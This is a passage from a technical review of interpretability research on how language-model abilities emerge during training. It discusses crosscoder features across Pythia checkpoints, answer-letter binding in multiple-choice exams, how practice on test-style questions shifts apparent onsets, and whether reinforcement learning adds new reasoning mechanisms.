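Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, were among the first to use crosscoders in this way. Let aₜ(x) be the activation vector of checkpoint t at token x. The crosscoder reads the vectors from all the checkpoints together:

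f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜaₜ(x) + b)

Here Eₜ is a matrix of encoder weights for checkpoint t, b is a constant vector, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each entry fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i, a single number that all the checkpoints share. The crosscoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations with a separate decoder:

âₜ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢₜ + bₜ

The decoder vector dᵢₜ points in the direction that represents feature i at checkpoint t, and its length measures how strongly the feature is present there. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an activation of 2 on "teachers", and its decoder vector has a length of 0.02 at step 500 and 1 at step 20,000. The feature then adds a vector of length 0.04 to the reconstruction at step 500 and a vector of length 2 to the reconstruction at step 20,000.

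Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

L(x) = Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x)‖dᵢₜ‖)

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the real and rebuilt activations. λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty, and Ω rises with a feature's contribution but levels off, so the penalty depends mostly on how many features are active. At a checkpoint that lacks a feature, a long decoder vector would increase both terms, so training shortens it. If the penalty didn't include the decoder vector's length, the crosscoder could keep the penalty small by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢₜ very long.

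To check that length is a good measure of strength, Ge and colleagues trained probes on each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes made fewer errors where the decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. However, even a feature absent from a checkpoint has a decoder vector with a small positive length, because this made the crosscoder work better. A very short vector before an onset could therefore be a weak early version of the feature, as gradual strengthening predicts, or a by-product of the method.

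### A common starting point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer in each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000, including all 20 published checkpoints from before step 10,000. The largest crosscoder for the smaller model had 98,304 features, 128 times the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

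Some features existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at different times afterwards. Two more Pythia models with different random seeds and a GPT-2 model had the same starting point.

The loss had already fallen a long way by then. Ge and colleagues found that the models had mostly learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The early loss was close to the lowest value possible with these statistics alone. This early drop in pretraining loss therefore needed few of the features that formed later.

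A common starting point also doesn't explain why abilities appear at different times. The ten 410-million-parameter Pythia runs all learned to copy number strings, but at widely varying points in training. Something must have delayed the slower runs after most features had begun to form.

Decoder directions from before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. The directions then rotated more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from soon after step 1,000. The early change is less dramatic than it sounds, because Ge and colleagues calculated it for features that barely existed before that step. A very short decoder vector has no reliable direction, and two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal.

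Some features also formed abruptly and others gradually. The speed is hard to measure for features that formed late, because the selected checkpoints after step 47,000 are about 13,700 steps (29 billion tokens) apart.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that connects varied contexts). The correlation between rating and peak time was 0.309, so complexity accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in timing.

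### The effect of features on task scores

To find out which features affected a task, Ge and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one with a plural subject and one with a singular subject. They estimated each feature's effect on the score m as

[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)] × ∂m/∂fᵢ

where x and x̃ are the two prompts. If a feature's activation is 2 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and each unit adds 0.3 to the model's preference for "are" over "is", its estimated effect is 0.6. In practice, they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two prompts, because the effect of a feature can change with its strength.

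For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb, or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, much as attention heads replace one another in Pythia's circuits.

The researchers then tested the highest-ranked features by removing them or by removing all the others. On subject–verb agreement and an induction task, removing a few tens of features eliminated most of the performance at each checkpoint, and keeping only those features restored most of it. Random features had far less effect. On indirect object identification, removing the top features greatly reduced performance, but keeping only those features did not restore the ability, so the task evidently depends on other information from the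 same layer.

These experiments show that the features matter at a given checkpoint, but not that an ability was waiting for one of them to form.

### When a feature becomes important

A feature can be present for some time before it affects a particular answer. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, proposed a measure of when it starts to matter, which they call relative indirect effect, or RelIE. They first estimate how much the model's preference for the correct answer would change if they set the feature to zero. They do this at each checkpoint, then divide the size of each effect by the total:

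RelIEᵢₜ = |IEᵢₜ| / Σₛ |IEᵢₛ|

IEᵢₜ is the effect of feature i at checkpoint t, and the sum covers all the checkpoints in the comparison. A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 at three checkpoints has RelIE values of 10%, 30% and 60%.

Bayazit and colleagues applied this to subject–verb agreement in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same until 286 billion. These are some of its features:

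| What activates the feature | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied more on features for particular words and word fragments, and later more on features for grammatical categories. Much of this change came after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo's activations also kept changing between 33 billion and 3 trillion training tokens, while its accuracy stayed mostly flat.

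BLOOM, a multilingual model, had similar accuracy after 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, but at the later checkpoint several languages shared more of the important features. The overlap was largest among languages with a Latin script. Most of the features Hindi shared with other languages responded only to punctuation or brackets.

New features can therefore become important without any visible onset. But accuracy measures only whether the model gives the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one, so the late features may have helped by widening that gap.

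RelIE ignores the direction of an effect, so a feature that lowers the correct answer's log-probability by 0.5 at one checkpoint and raises it by 0.5 at another seems equally important at both. This matters in Pythia, where some attention heads push the model towards the wrong name early in training. Bayazit and colleagues also plotted the signed effects of the strongest features, which would reveal such a reversal. With only three checkpoints, the preposition feature's rise can be dated only to between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

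Comparing RelIE with decoder length could help separate the hypotheses. If a feature is already strong before the onset but affects the answer only afterwards, the model probably lacked a connection to it, as new assembly predicts. If its decoder length and its effect grow together from small values, gradual strengthening is more likely.

### Apparent thresholds in training and size

Crosscoders normally compare checkpoints of one model. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) also compared models of different sizes. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using exam questions from MMLU and a harder version of it. Its features covered topics such as Newton's laws and Socratic philosophy. The researchers counted how many of these features were active in earlier checkpoints and smaller models, and reported sharp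 thresholds in both training and scale.

Fewer than 3% of the features were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share then rose unevenly, with the largest increase, 56 percentage points, between steps 30,000 and 40,000. It also rose with model size, from under 5% at 160 million parameters to about 95% at 410 million.

These thresholds may reflect the autoencoder more than the models. An autoencoder fitted to the final checkpoint can detect a feature in an earlier checkpoint only if that checkpoint represents it in nearly the same direction. He and colleagues ran a similar test on the readout matrix of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, and an autoencoder trained on the final version failed on early ones. Sawmya and colleagues also found a fall of 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000. The model is unlikely to have forgotten a third of these topics and relearned them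 soon afterwards. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that its representations may have been reorganising.

The comparison across model sizes has a similar problem. To use one autoencoder for every model, the researchers rotated each smaller model's activations to match the largest model's as closely as possible. One measure of the match, which compares the angles between pairs of activation vectors, was only 0.34 for the smallest model and rose sharply starting at 410 million parameters. The number of active features jumps at the same size, so the jump could reflect a better match. The autoencoder also allows only one active feature per question, so a small shift in all the activations could replace many features at once.

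Even a real topic feature would not be nearly enough to answer exam questions, because a model can identify a chemistry question without having learned any chemistry. Du and colleagues' smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, stayed close to chance on MMLU.

### Features that last through training

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, returned to separate autoencoders and matched their features by the tokens that activate them. They compared activations on 20,000 tokens at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, and matched two features if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.5. A feature can still be matched however much its direction changes, as long as it responds to much the same text.

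About 50 features in each model lasted through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of these, 73% in the 160-million-parameter model and 59% in the 410-million-parameter model were present by step 1,000. But the four-checkpoint requirement favours early features. The last four checkpoints are at steps 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, so a feature that first appears at step 80,000 or later cannot qualify.

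The lasting features' firing patterns had largely settled by step 1,000, but their directions kept changing for most of training. When the researchers put the directions from step 1,000 into the final 160-million-parameter model, its loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features. The later layers of the trained model evidently can't use the old directions. So a feature can keep responding to the same text while its connections to the rest of the network change completely.

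About a third of the lasting features were already weakly active at step 0, before training. This is poor evidence that useful mechanisms already existed and gradually strengthened, because even a random network produces different activations for different words, and an autoencoder can find features in those activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of untrained networks.

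It is also unclear what the lasting features do. Removing all 51 from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar group of less persistent features, and the confidence intervals overlap. The difference was clearer in the larger model, where the loss rose by 0.52 and 0.14 respectively. But in the smaller model, almost all of the increase came from 19 features that the researchers could not interpret confidently, such as one that responds to the symbol for unreadable characters. Removing the other 32 raised the loss by only 0.001. These results don't connect the lasting features to a particular emergent ability.

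### Split features and late induction features

A crosscoder can split one feature into several because it gives each feature a nearly identical firing pattern at every checkpoint. Suppose a model has a feature for the word "woman" that gradually broadens until it responds to all nouns for people. The crosscoder can represent changes in the feature's strength and direction, but it can't easily represent changes in which words activate it. So it may show the broadening as one feature disappearing and another replacing it, which would make a gradual change look like the assembly of something new.

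Ge and colleagues found a case like this in the 160-million-parameter model. Three features responded to long stretches of repeated text, but each began and ended abruptly in a different part of training. A larger crosscoder split the same concept into more features, but exactly one of them was active at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, so the model had probably represented repetition continuously. Ge and colleagues consider such splitting rare and found it mostly among features that are active very often.

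Splitting may help explain why induction features peaked so late in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Its features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction heads form in Pythia near step 1,000, but the induction features mostly peaked between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If the crosscoder had split an early induction feature, its later pieces would peak long after the heads had formed. But the crosscoder for this model was smaller, which makes splitting less likely.

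A simpler explanation is that the two dates measure different events. Researchers date a head from when its attention pattern first appears, but a feature peaks when its decoder vector is longest, which can be long after it began to form. An induction feature must also respond to the second appearance of a phrase but not the first. Once a general induction head can copy any token, the model can continue to develop features for particular kinds of repetition for the rest of training. The late peaks therefore don't show that a new copying circuit formed at step 10,000.

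The opposite error, merging two unrelated features, seems less likely. If the features respond to different text, giving them a single shared activation would add both when only one belongs, which would make the reconstruction worse. But the crosscoder could still merge features that respond to the same text and have different roles. For example, a model might use plural nouns to choose a verb at one checkpoint and a pronoun at another.

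Researchers can look for splits by training crosscoders of several sizes and checking whether a feature that disappears has a successor with a similar direction. Merged features are harder to detect because researchers would have to compare what each checkpoint does with the feature.

### New features and new mechanisms

A feature describes what the activations contain, while a mechanism is the computation that produces and uses the feature. The crosscoders discussed here each cover a single layer, so they don't show how earlier layers compute a feature or how later layers use it. An existing circuit can produce a new feature when it receives better input. In Park and colleagues' word-grid experiment, Llama 3.1 formed a new arrangement of activations without any change to its weights. Training can also create a new mechanism without adding a feature, by connecting two existing features for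 the first time.

Researchers also disagree about whether these features are the right units. *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability* objects to defining features as the basic parts of a network's algorithm, because a network may not implement one clean algorithm. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, disputes superposition, the theory that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. That theory is a main reason for using sparse autoencoders. Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable as they are, but calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could follow neurons from checkpoint to checkpoint, as Nikankin and colleagues did for arithmetic, and would not need to match features.

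Fully explaining how a model works has proved very difficult. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that, in a collection of small test models, the largest one the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers put substantial effort into a 432-parameter model but did not fully understand it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Anthropic's team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team now focuses more on research likely to help AI safety work within about 18 months.

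Even without a complete account of the model, researchers could test whether one onset involved a new mechanism. They could add a feature from a later checkpoint to a checkpoint from just before the onset and see whether the ability emerges, as Baherwani and colleagues did with attention patterns. This would work best for onsets well after step 1,000, when the later feature's direction is more likely to be meaningful in the earlier checkpoint.

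## Multiple-choice exams: answer format against knowledge

Most of the circuits that researchers have followed through training belong to tasks simple enough to describe exactly. MMLU covers many subjects and is much harder to describe, but all its questions make the same two demands. Take this invented one:

Which organ produces insulin?
- A. The liver
- B. The pancreas
- C. The kidney
- D. The spleen

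The model has to know that the answer is the pancreas and link the pancreas to the letter B, a step called symbol binding. A model could complete "Insulin comes from the" correctly and still answer A to every exam question. It would then score 25% if each letter is correct equally often.

A cloze test doesn't require the model to choose a letter. Researchers show the model the question without the options, calculate the probability of each answer's text, and count the most probable one as the model's choice. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, describes both formats and notes that cloze tests can't properly handle options such as "none of the above". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that the model also never compares the options directly.

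Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. It links its choice to the right letter on a share b of the questions, and otherwise picks a letter at random. If the two are independent, its score is 0.25 + 0.75kb. In the following example, knowledge grows evenly while binding appears late:

| Answers known (k) | Choices linked to the right letter (b) | Score with letters | Score if binding were perfect |
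|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 30% | 0% | 25% | 48% |
| 40% | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| 50% | 100% | 63% | 63% |
| 60% | 100% | 70% | 70% |

A continuous metric would not reveal the early knowledge, because the probability of the correct letter also stays at 0.25 until binding begins to work. This may be why Du and colleagues still saw an onset on MMLU, at a loss of about 2.2, when they measured the probability of the correct option.

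### How a model selects the letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) isolates the binding of answers to letters by using questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. Every model tested named the colour perfectly when there were no options, so any errors on the lettered version came from the format.

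They used patching to find where the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Instruct model, which has 32 layers, selects the answer letter. They ran the same question twice with the options in a different order, so that the answer was A in the first run and B in the second. They then copied the activations at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Copying the output of layer 24 changed the model's answer from A to B, while copying earlier layers did not. A single attention head in layer 24 caused this change.

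Attention heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 then increased the chosen letter's lead over the others. The MLPs raised the logits of all four letters without favouring the right one. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads contributed noticeably to any letter. The key layers were largely the same on the colour task and on harder tests, so the model seems to select letters by the same mechanism whatever the subject.

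The mechanism is partly specific to familiar letters. When the researchers labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the model first favoured A, B, C or D in its middle layers, although these letters were not in the prompt, and switched to the right symbol only at layer 29. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) had found a similar limit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads partly tracked an option's place in the list, but this did not fully explain their behaviour when the labels were random.

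Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that models choose an answer and match it to its letter at different points in the prompt. They trained probes on two newer models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using elementary science questions. Right after the last option, a probe could predict which option the model would choose. When the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, the probe could still identify the chosen option's position at that point, but not its letter, which became readable only near the end of the prompt.

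However, patching the winner signal right after the last option had almost no effect on the answer, while patching it at the final token had a large effect. The early signal may reach the output in a different form from the one the probe reads. Even trained models can lose a correct choice in the last steps. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) recovered the right option from the attention scores of middle-layer heads on questions that the model answered incorrectly.

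### When the format appears in training

Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested checkpoints of Olmo 7B from before its instruction training. On the colour task, accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000. Some of the checkpoints that had mastered this task still did poorly on the harder tests, evidently because they lacked the knowledge and not because they couldn't use the answer letters.

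This looks like the assembly of a new circuit, but accuracy makes it seem more sudden than it was. At steps 100,000 and 200,000, the model ranked the right letter first by only a small margin, and that margin kept growing with further training. Accuracy depends only on which letter ranks first, so a binding circuit that strengthened steadily could have produced the same jump once it outweighed any bias towards one letter.

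Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the layer-24 head in the finished Instruct model and did not patch between checkpoints, so it is unclear whether this head formed at the onset. One could test this directly by copying the head's attention pattern from the step-100,000 checkpoint into the step-80,000 checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues used this method to study number copying in Pythia.

Experiments on small models suggest that general binding mechanisms depend on varied training data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the next word is "tall". With a larger vocabulary, the models relied more on an abstract identifier that links each name to its attribute. Exam questions may encourage a similar mechanism, since the letter B stands for a different answer in each question.

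### Tests that are harder for small models

If a test also requires a skill unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure, weaker models may fail because they lack that skill. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, borrowed this idea from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test just because the question is confusing. They gave 13 open models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, more and less demanding versions of four tests and compared the results.

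In one test, similar to a multiple-choice exam, the model read two sentences and had to answer "1" or "2" to say which was more grammatical. In a less demanding version, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance when answering with a number, but comparing the probabilities generally gave better results.

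The gap between the versions was usually larger in smaller models. This trend was statistically significant on three of the four tests, but the gap hardly changed with size in the Pythia family. On two of the tests, the researchers also evaluated OLMo 7B at ten training checkpoints, and it showed progress earlier on the less demanding version. Changing only the form of the question can therefore greatly shift the point in training at which an ability first appears.

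An easier version can also overstate a model's ability. On trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, Hu and Frank counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. The small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability, but they gave some other, unusual answer a higher probability than either. A good score on this version is therefore weak evidence that they could solve the problem.

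### The onset after practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older ones. The researchers suspected that developers had started including more exam-style questions in pretraining.

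Researchers trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from tests other than MMLU. The difference between older and newer models then fell to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Without this extra training, the difference was also only 0.8 points when they tested the models on MMLU in cloze form. The newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

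On ARC and HellaSwag, two tests that normally use the cloze format, newer models had no clear advantage. When the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options, a gap of 11 to 12 points appeared, and practice again removed it.

To locate the onset, they modelled accuracy as

A = α max(0, log C − c) + r,

where C is pretraining compute, r is the chance score, and c is the logarithm of the compute at which accuracy starts to rise. They fitted this to the older models after different amounts of practice:

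| Practice questions | Compute at the MMLU onset (FLOPs) | R² of a straight line through the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

After training on 64,000 questions, the onset came at about one twenty-third of the original compute, roughly the scale of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model instead of a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Scores also rose much more evenly with the logarithm of compute. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not remove the original onset, but cloze tests gave a smoother curve even when scored by accuracy.

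Both changes suggest that the models had useful knowledge well before they could show it by choosing a letter. Practice may also have taught them some facts, since the questions came from other exams. But the practice totaled only about 30 million tokens, and after 6,400 questions the onset had already moved to less than half the original compute.

Cloze scores also depend on more than knowledge. In *Models Know Models Best* (2026), one model scored 32–42% on MMLU with letters and 34–38% in cloze form, while another scored about 57% with letters but only 38–43% in cloze form. A model that has learned the format can benefit from seeing the options, so cloze tests are more useful for tracking early progress than for measuring a strong model's knowledge. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) also favours cloze scores for tracking a 1.6-billion-parameter model during pretraining.

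### What finetuning reveals about existing mechanisms

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues used a similar shift to predict onsets. They finetuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, for example, they trained on one set of questions and tested on another. After finetuning, the onset came at a higher pretraining loss, and more finetuning data moved it higher still. The shift was similar for models of different sizes with the same loss.

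They modelled the loss at the onset as

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of finetuning examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. To predict the onset without finetuning, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, they predicted the onset to within 0.1 units of loss on four tests. On MMLU, the prediction still worked with models trained on less than a quarter of the compute of the first model to beat chance.

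Checkpoints from further before the onset needed more finetuning to beat chance. Something relevant to the exam must therefore have been improving while the ordinary score was flat, which is evidence against the ability starting from nothing at the onset. The improvement could have been in knowledge, in the components used for binding, or in both.

The size of the change needed is also informative. In low-rank finetuning, researchers leave each weight matrix W as it is and add a small correction. The smallest version, rank 1, adds the product of two vectors:

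(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(v·x)

Rank-1 finetuning moved the MMLU onset about as far as finetuning all the weights, although it adjusts only 8,192 numbers in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, instead of almost 17 million. Such a small change is unlikely to have supplied most of the knowledge that MMLU's many subjects require.

But a rank-1 correction could supply a missing connection. It adds the direction u to the output whenever the input contains the direction v. In an attention head, this could make the final token attend to the winning option, even if it had not done so before. The success of rank-1 finetuning therefore suggests that most of the circuit's components were already present, but not that the circuit was complete.

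Giving the model five worked examples instead of none did not noticeably move the onset. Neither did prefix tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a few trained vectors before the prompt. The weaker models apparently needed more than a clearer explanation of the format. Snell and colleagues say they don't know whether finetuning brings out a hidden ability or speeds up a change already under way.

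### Facts learned one format at a time

The division between format and knowledge is less clean than the formula with k and b implies. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 simple facts, such as countries' capitals, in six formats across 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. They counted a format as learned once the model reliably gave the right answer for at least a quarter of the facts:

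| Format | Learned by |
|---|---|
| Completing a sentence, or filling in a blank | Step 70,000 |
| Answering an open question | Step 85,000 |
| Choosing among four options | Step 99,000 |
| Choosing the option that is not correct | Step 868,000 |
| Judging a statement true or false | The final stage of pretraining |

This order is consistent with models learning facts before they can use them in an exam, though the first three dates come from neighbouring checkpoints. If a fact is stored once and the model can access it in every format, the model should be able to use the fact in a given format as soon as it has learned both. This held for 72% of the facts tested in the four-option format, but failed in 48% of cases across all formats.

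Elhelo and colleagues then looked for components that a model needs for one fact in one format. For a set of facts about official languages, switching off these components in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy by 29–89% in the target format, but by no more than 8% in other formats. The search rewarded components with this property, so it shows that separate components exist, not that most of a fact's storage is separate. Even so, learning the exam format may involve more than attaching letters to a finished store of facts, because some facts may need their own connections to the format.

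For MMLU, the answer format probably explains most of the delay before the onset, and gradually growing knowledge most of the rise afterwards. The best evidence for the role of format is the shift by a factor of 23, and the best evidence for the role of knowledge is the smoother cloze curves. Du and colleagues' models may contradict this explanation, because they improved on RACE, another multiple-choice test, from the start of training. If they had to answer RACE with letters, they must have had some ability to link answers to letters before the MMLU onset. If the researchers compared the texts of the answers instead, the early improvement is consistent with the explanation.

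The evidence is weaker on whether the format circuit is new. Its rapid appearance on the colour task and the success of very small weight changes are consistent with either a newly formed connection between existing parts or a weak connection that training strengthened.

### Problems with open answers

GSM8K has no lettered answer choices, so symbol binding can't explain its onset, but practice still had a large effect. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues finetuned their models on about 600,000 mathematics problems, the newer models' 19-point advantage on GSM8K fell to 0.5 points, and the onset moved to lower compute. Snell and colleagues saw the same kind of shift in OpenLLaMA.

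The shift on GSM8K is harder to interpret than the one on MMLU. Practice with multiple-choice questions from other exams teaches a model few of the facts that MMLU tests, whereas practice with mathematics problems teaches it not only how to present a solution but also which operations to use and how to carry them out, which is the ability GSM8K is supposed to measure. GSM8K also has no equivalent of a cloze test that removes the format and leaves the reasoning. Comparing the probabilities of a few possible final answers would show whether the model assigns the highest probability to the right one, but a model that needs to write out the steps might fail this test too.

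Harder open-ended tasks can behave the same way. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16% of the programming problems in APPS. After finetuning, the Llama 2 models showed an onset of success. Snell and colleagues used it to predict that a model trained on the same data would begin to succeed without finetuning at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check this because Meta did not release a Llama 2 model of that size.

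Finetuning models below the GSM8K onset only on problems with one-step solutions, then testing them on longer ones, could separate presentation from reasoning. If they improved as much as models finetuned on long solutions, they could probably already combine the steps and mainly needed to learn how to write an answer. If they improved only on one-step problems, the models finetuned on long solutions must have learned something more.

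## Reasoning abilities that appear after reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own solutions, whereas the models that researchers finetuned on mathematics problems learned from solutions that someone else had written. The training problems have answers that a program can check, such as a number or code that must pass certain tests. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

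GRPO, a common algorithm for this, weights each solution by comparing its reward r with the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two out of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model can therefore learn directly only from problems it already solves occasionally.

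Models trained with reinforcement learning began to write much longer solutions, in which they checked their results, noticed mistakes and tried other approaches. Researchers called these behaviours emergent because they also appeared when training started from a pretrained base model, without any examples of such reasoning. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists self-verification and parallel reasoning among the behaviours that arose in a trillion-parameter model.

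The question is still whether a new ability needs a new mechanism, but the comparison is between a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss can't be used to answer it, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Researchers can look for an ability in the base model by giving it more attempts at each problem. The metric pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled solutions is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts therefore has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

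Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their trained successors in this way on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 821 mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

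| Training steps | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Self-correction also appeared before reinforcement learning. In one solution, the base model calculated a negative number of residents, wrote that this was impossible, and started again.

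That solution also shows a weakness of the metric. Yue and colleagues present it as correct, but it reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors of 100 cancel out. They did check for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had sound reasoning in at least one solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

They also tested whether the base model was likely to write the trained model's solutions. On two AIME problems, the base model assigned those solutions about the same perplexity as its own more typical ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes a similar argument, citing findings that reinforcement learning barely changes the next-token probabilities at most positions and never introduces tokens outside the base model's distribution. The second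 point is weak because the softmax gives every token some probability, so any solution is within the base model's distribution in that sense.

A base model's success over many attempts doesn't show that it has the trained model's mechanism. Suppose a problem requires ten choices between two options, and the base model chooses at random. It gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average, so its chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) is about 63%. If reinforcement learning built a circuit that made each choice correctly 95% of the time, the trained model would solve the problem in about 60% of single attempts. The circuit would be new, but the base model's pass@1024 would suggest that it already had the ability.

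### Steering the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, intervened inside the base model instead. They first trained a small sparse autoencoder on the trained model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its written reasoning. This sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories by their role in the reasoning. For each category, they then trained a vector to add to the base model's activations, which pushed the model towards that kind of reasoning step.

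They used these vectors to build a hybrid of the two models, which produces each token as follows:

1. Both models predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid uses that token.
3. If they disagree, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the base model predicts again with that category's vector added.

The researchers measured how much of the gap in accuracy between the base model and the trained model the hybrid closed. For four models trained with reinforcement learning, the average was about 76%:

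| Parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other problems from the MATH collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |

The hybrids steered only about 5–12% of tokens. Steering with a randomly chosen category closed 20–28% of the gap in the two models tested, and replacing the vectors with random directions made the base model worse.

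Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has. But on the two harder tests, the hybrids closed almost all of the gap in the two smaller models and only about half of it in the two larger ones. Something else must account for the rest, which could include new mechanisms or changes that 5 to 15 vectors cannot express.

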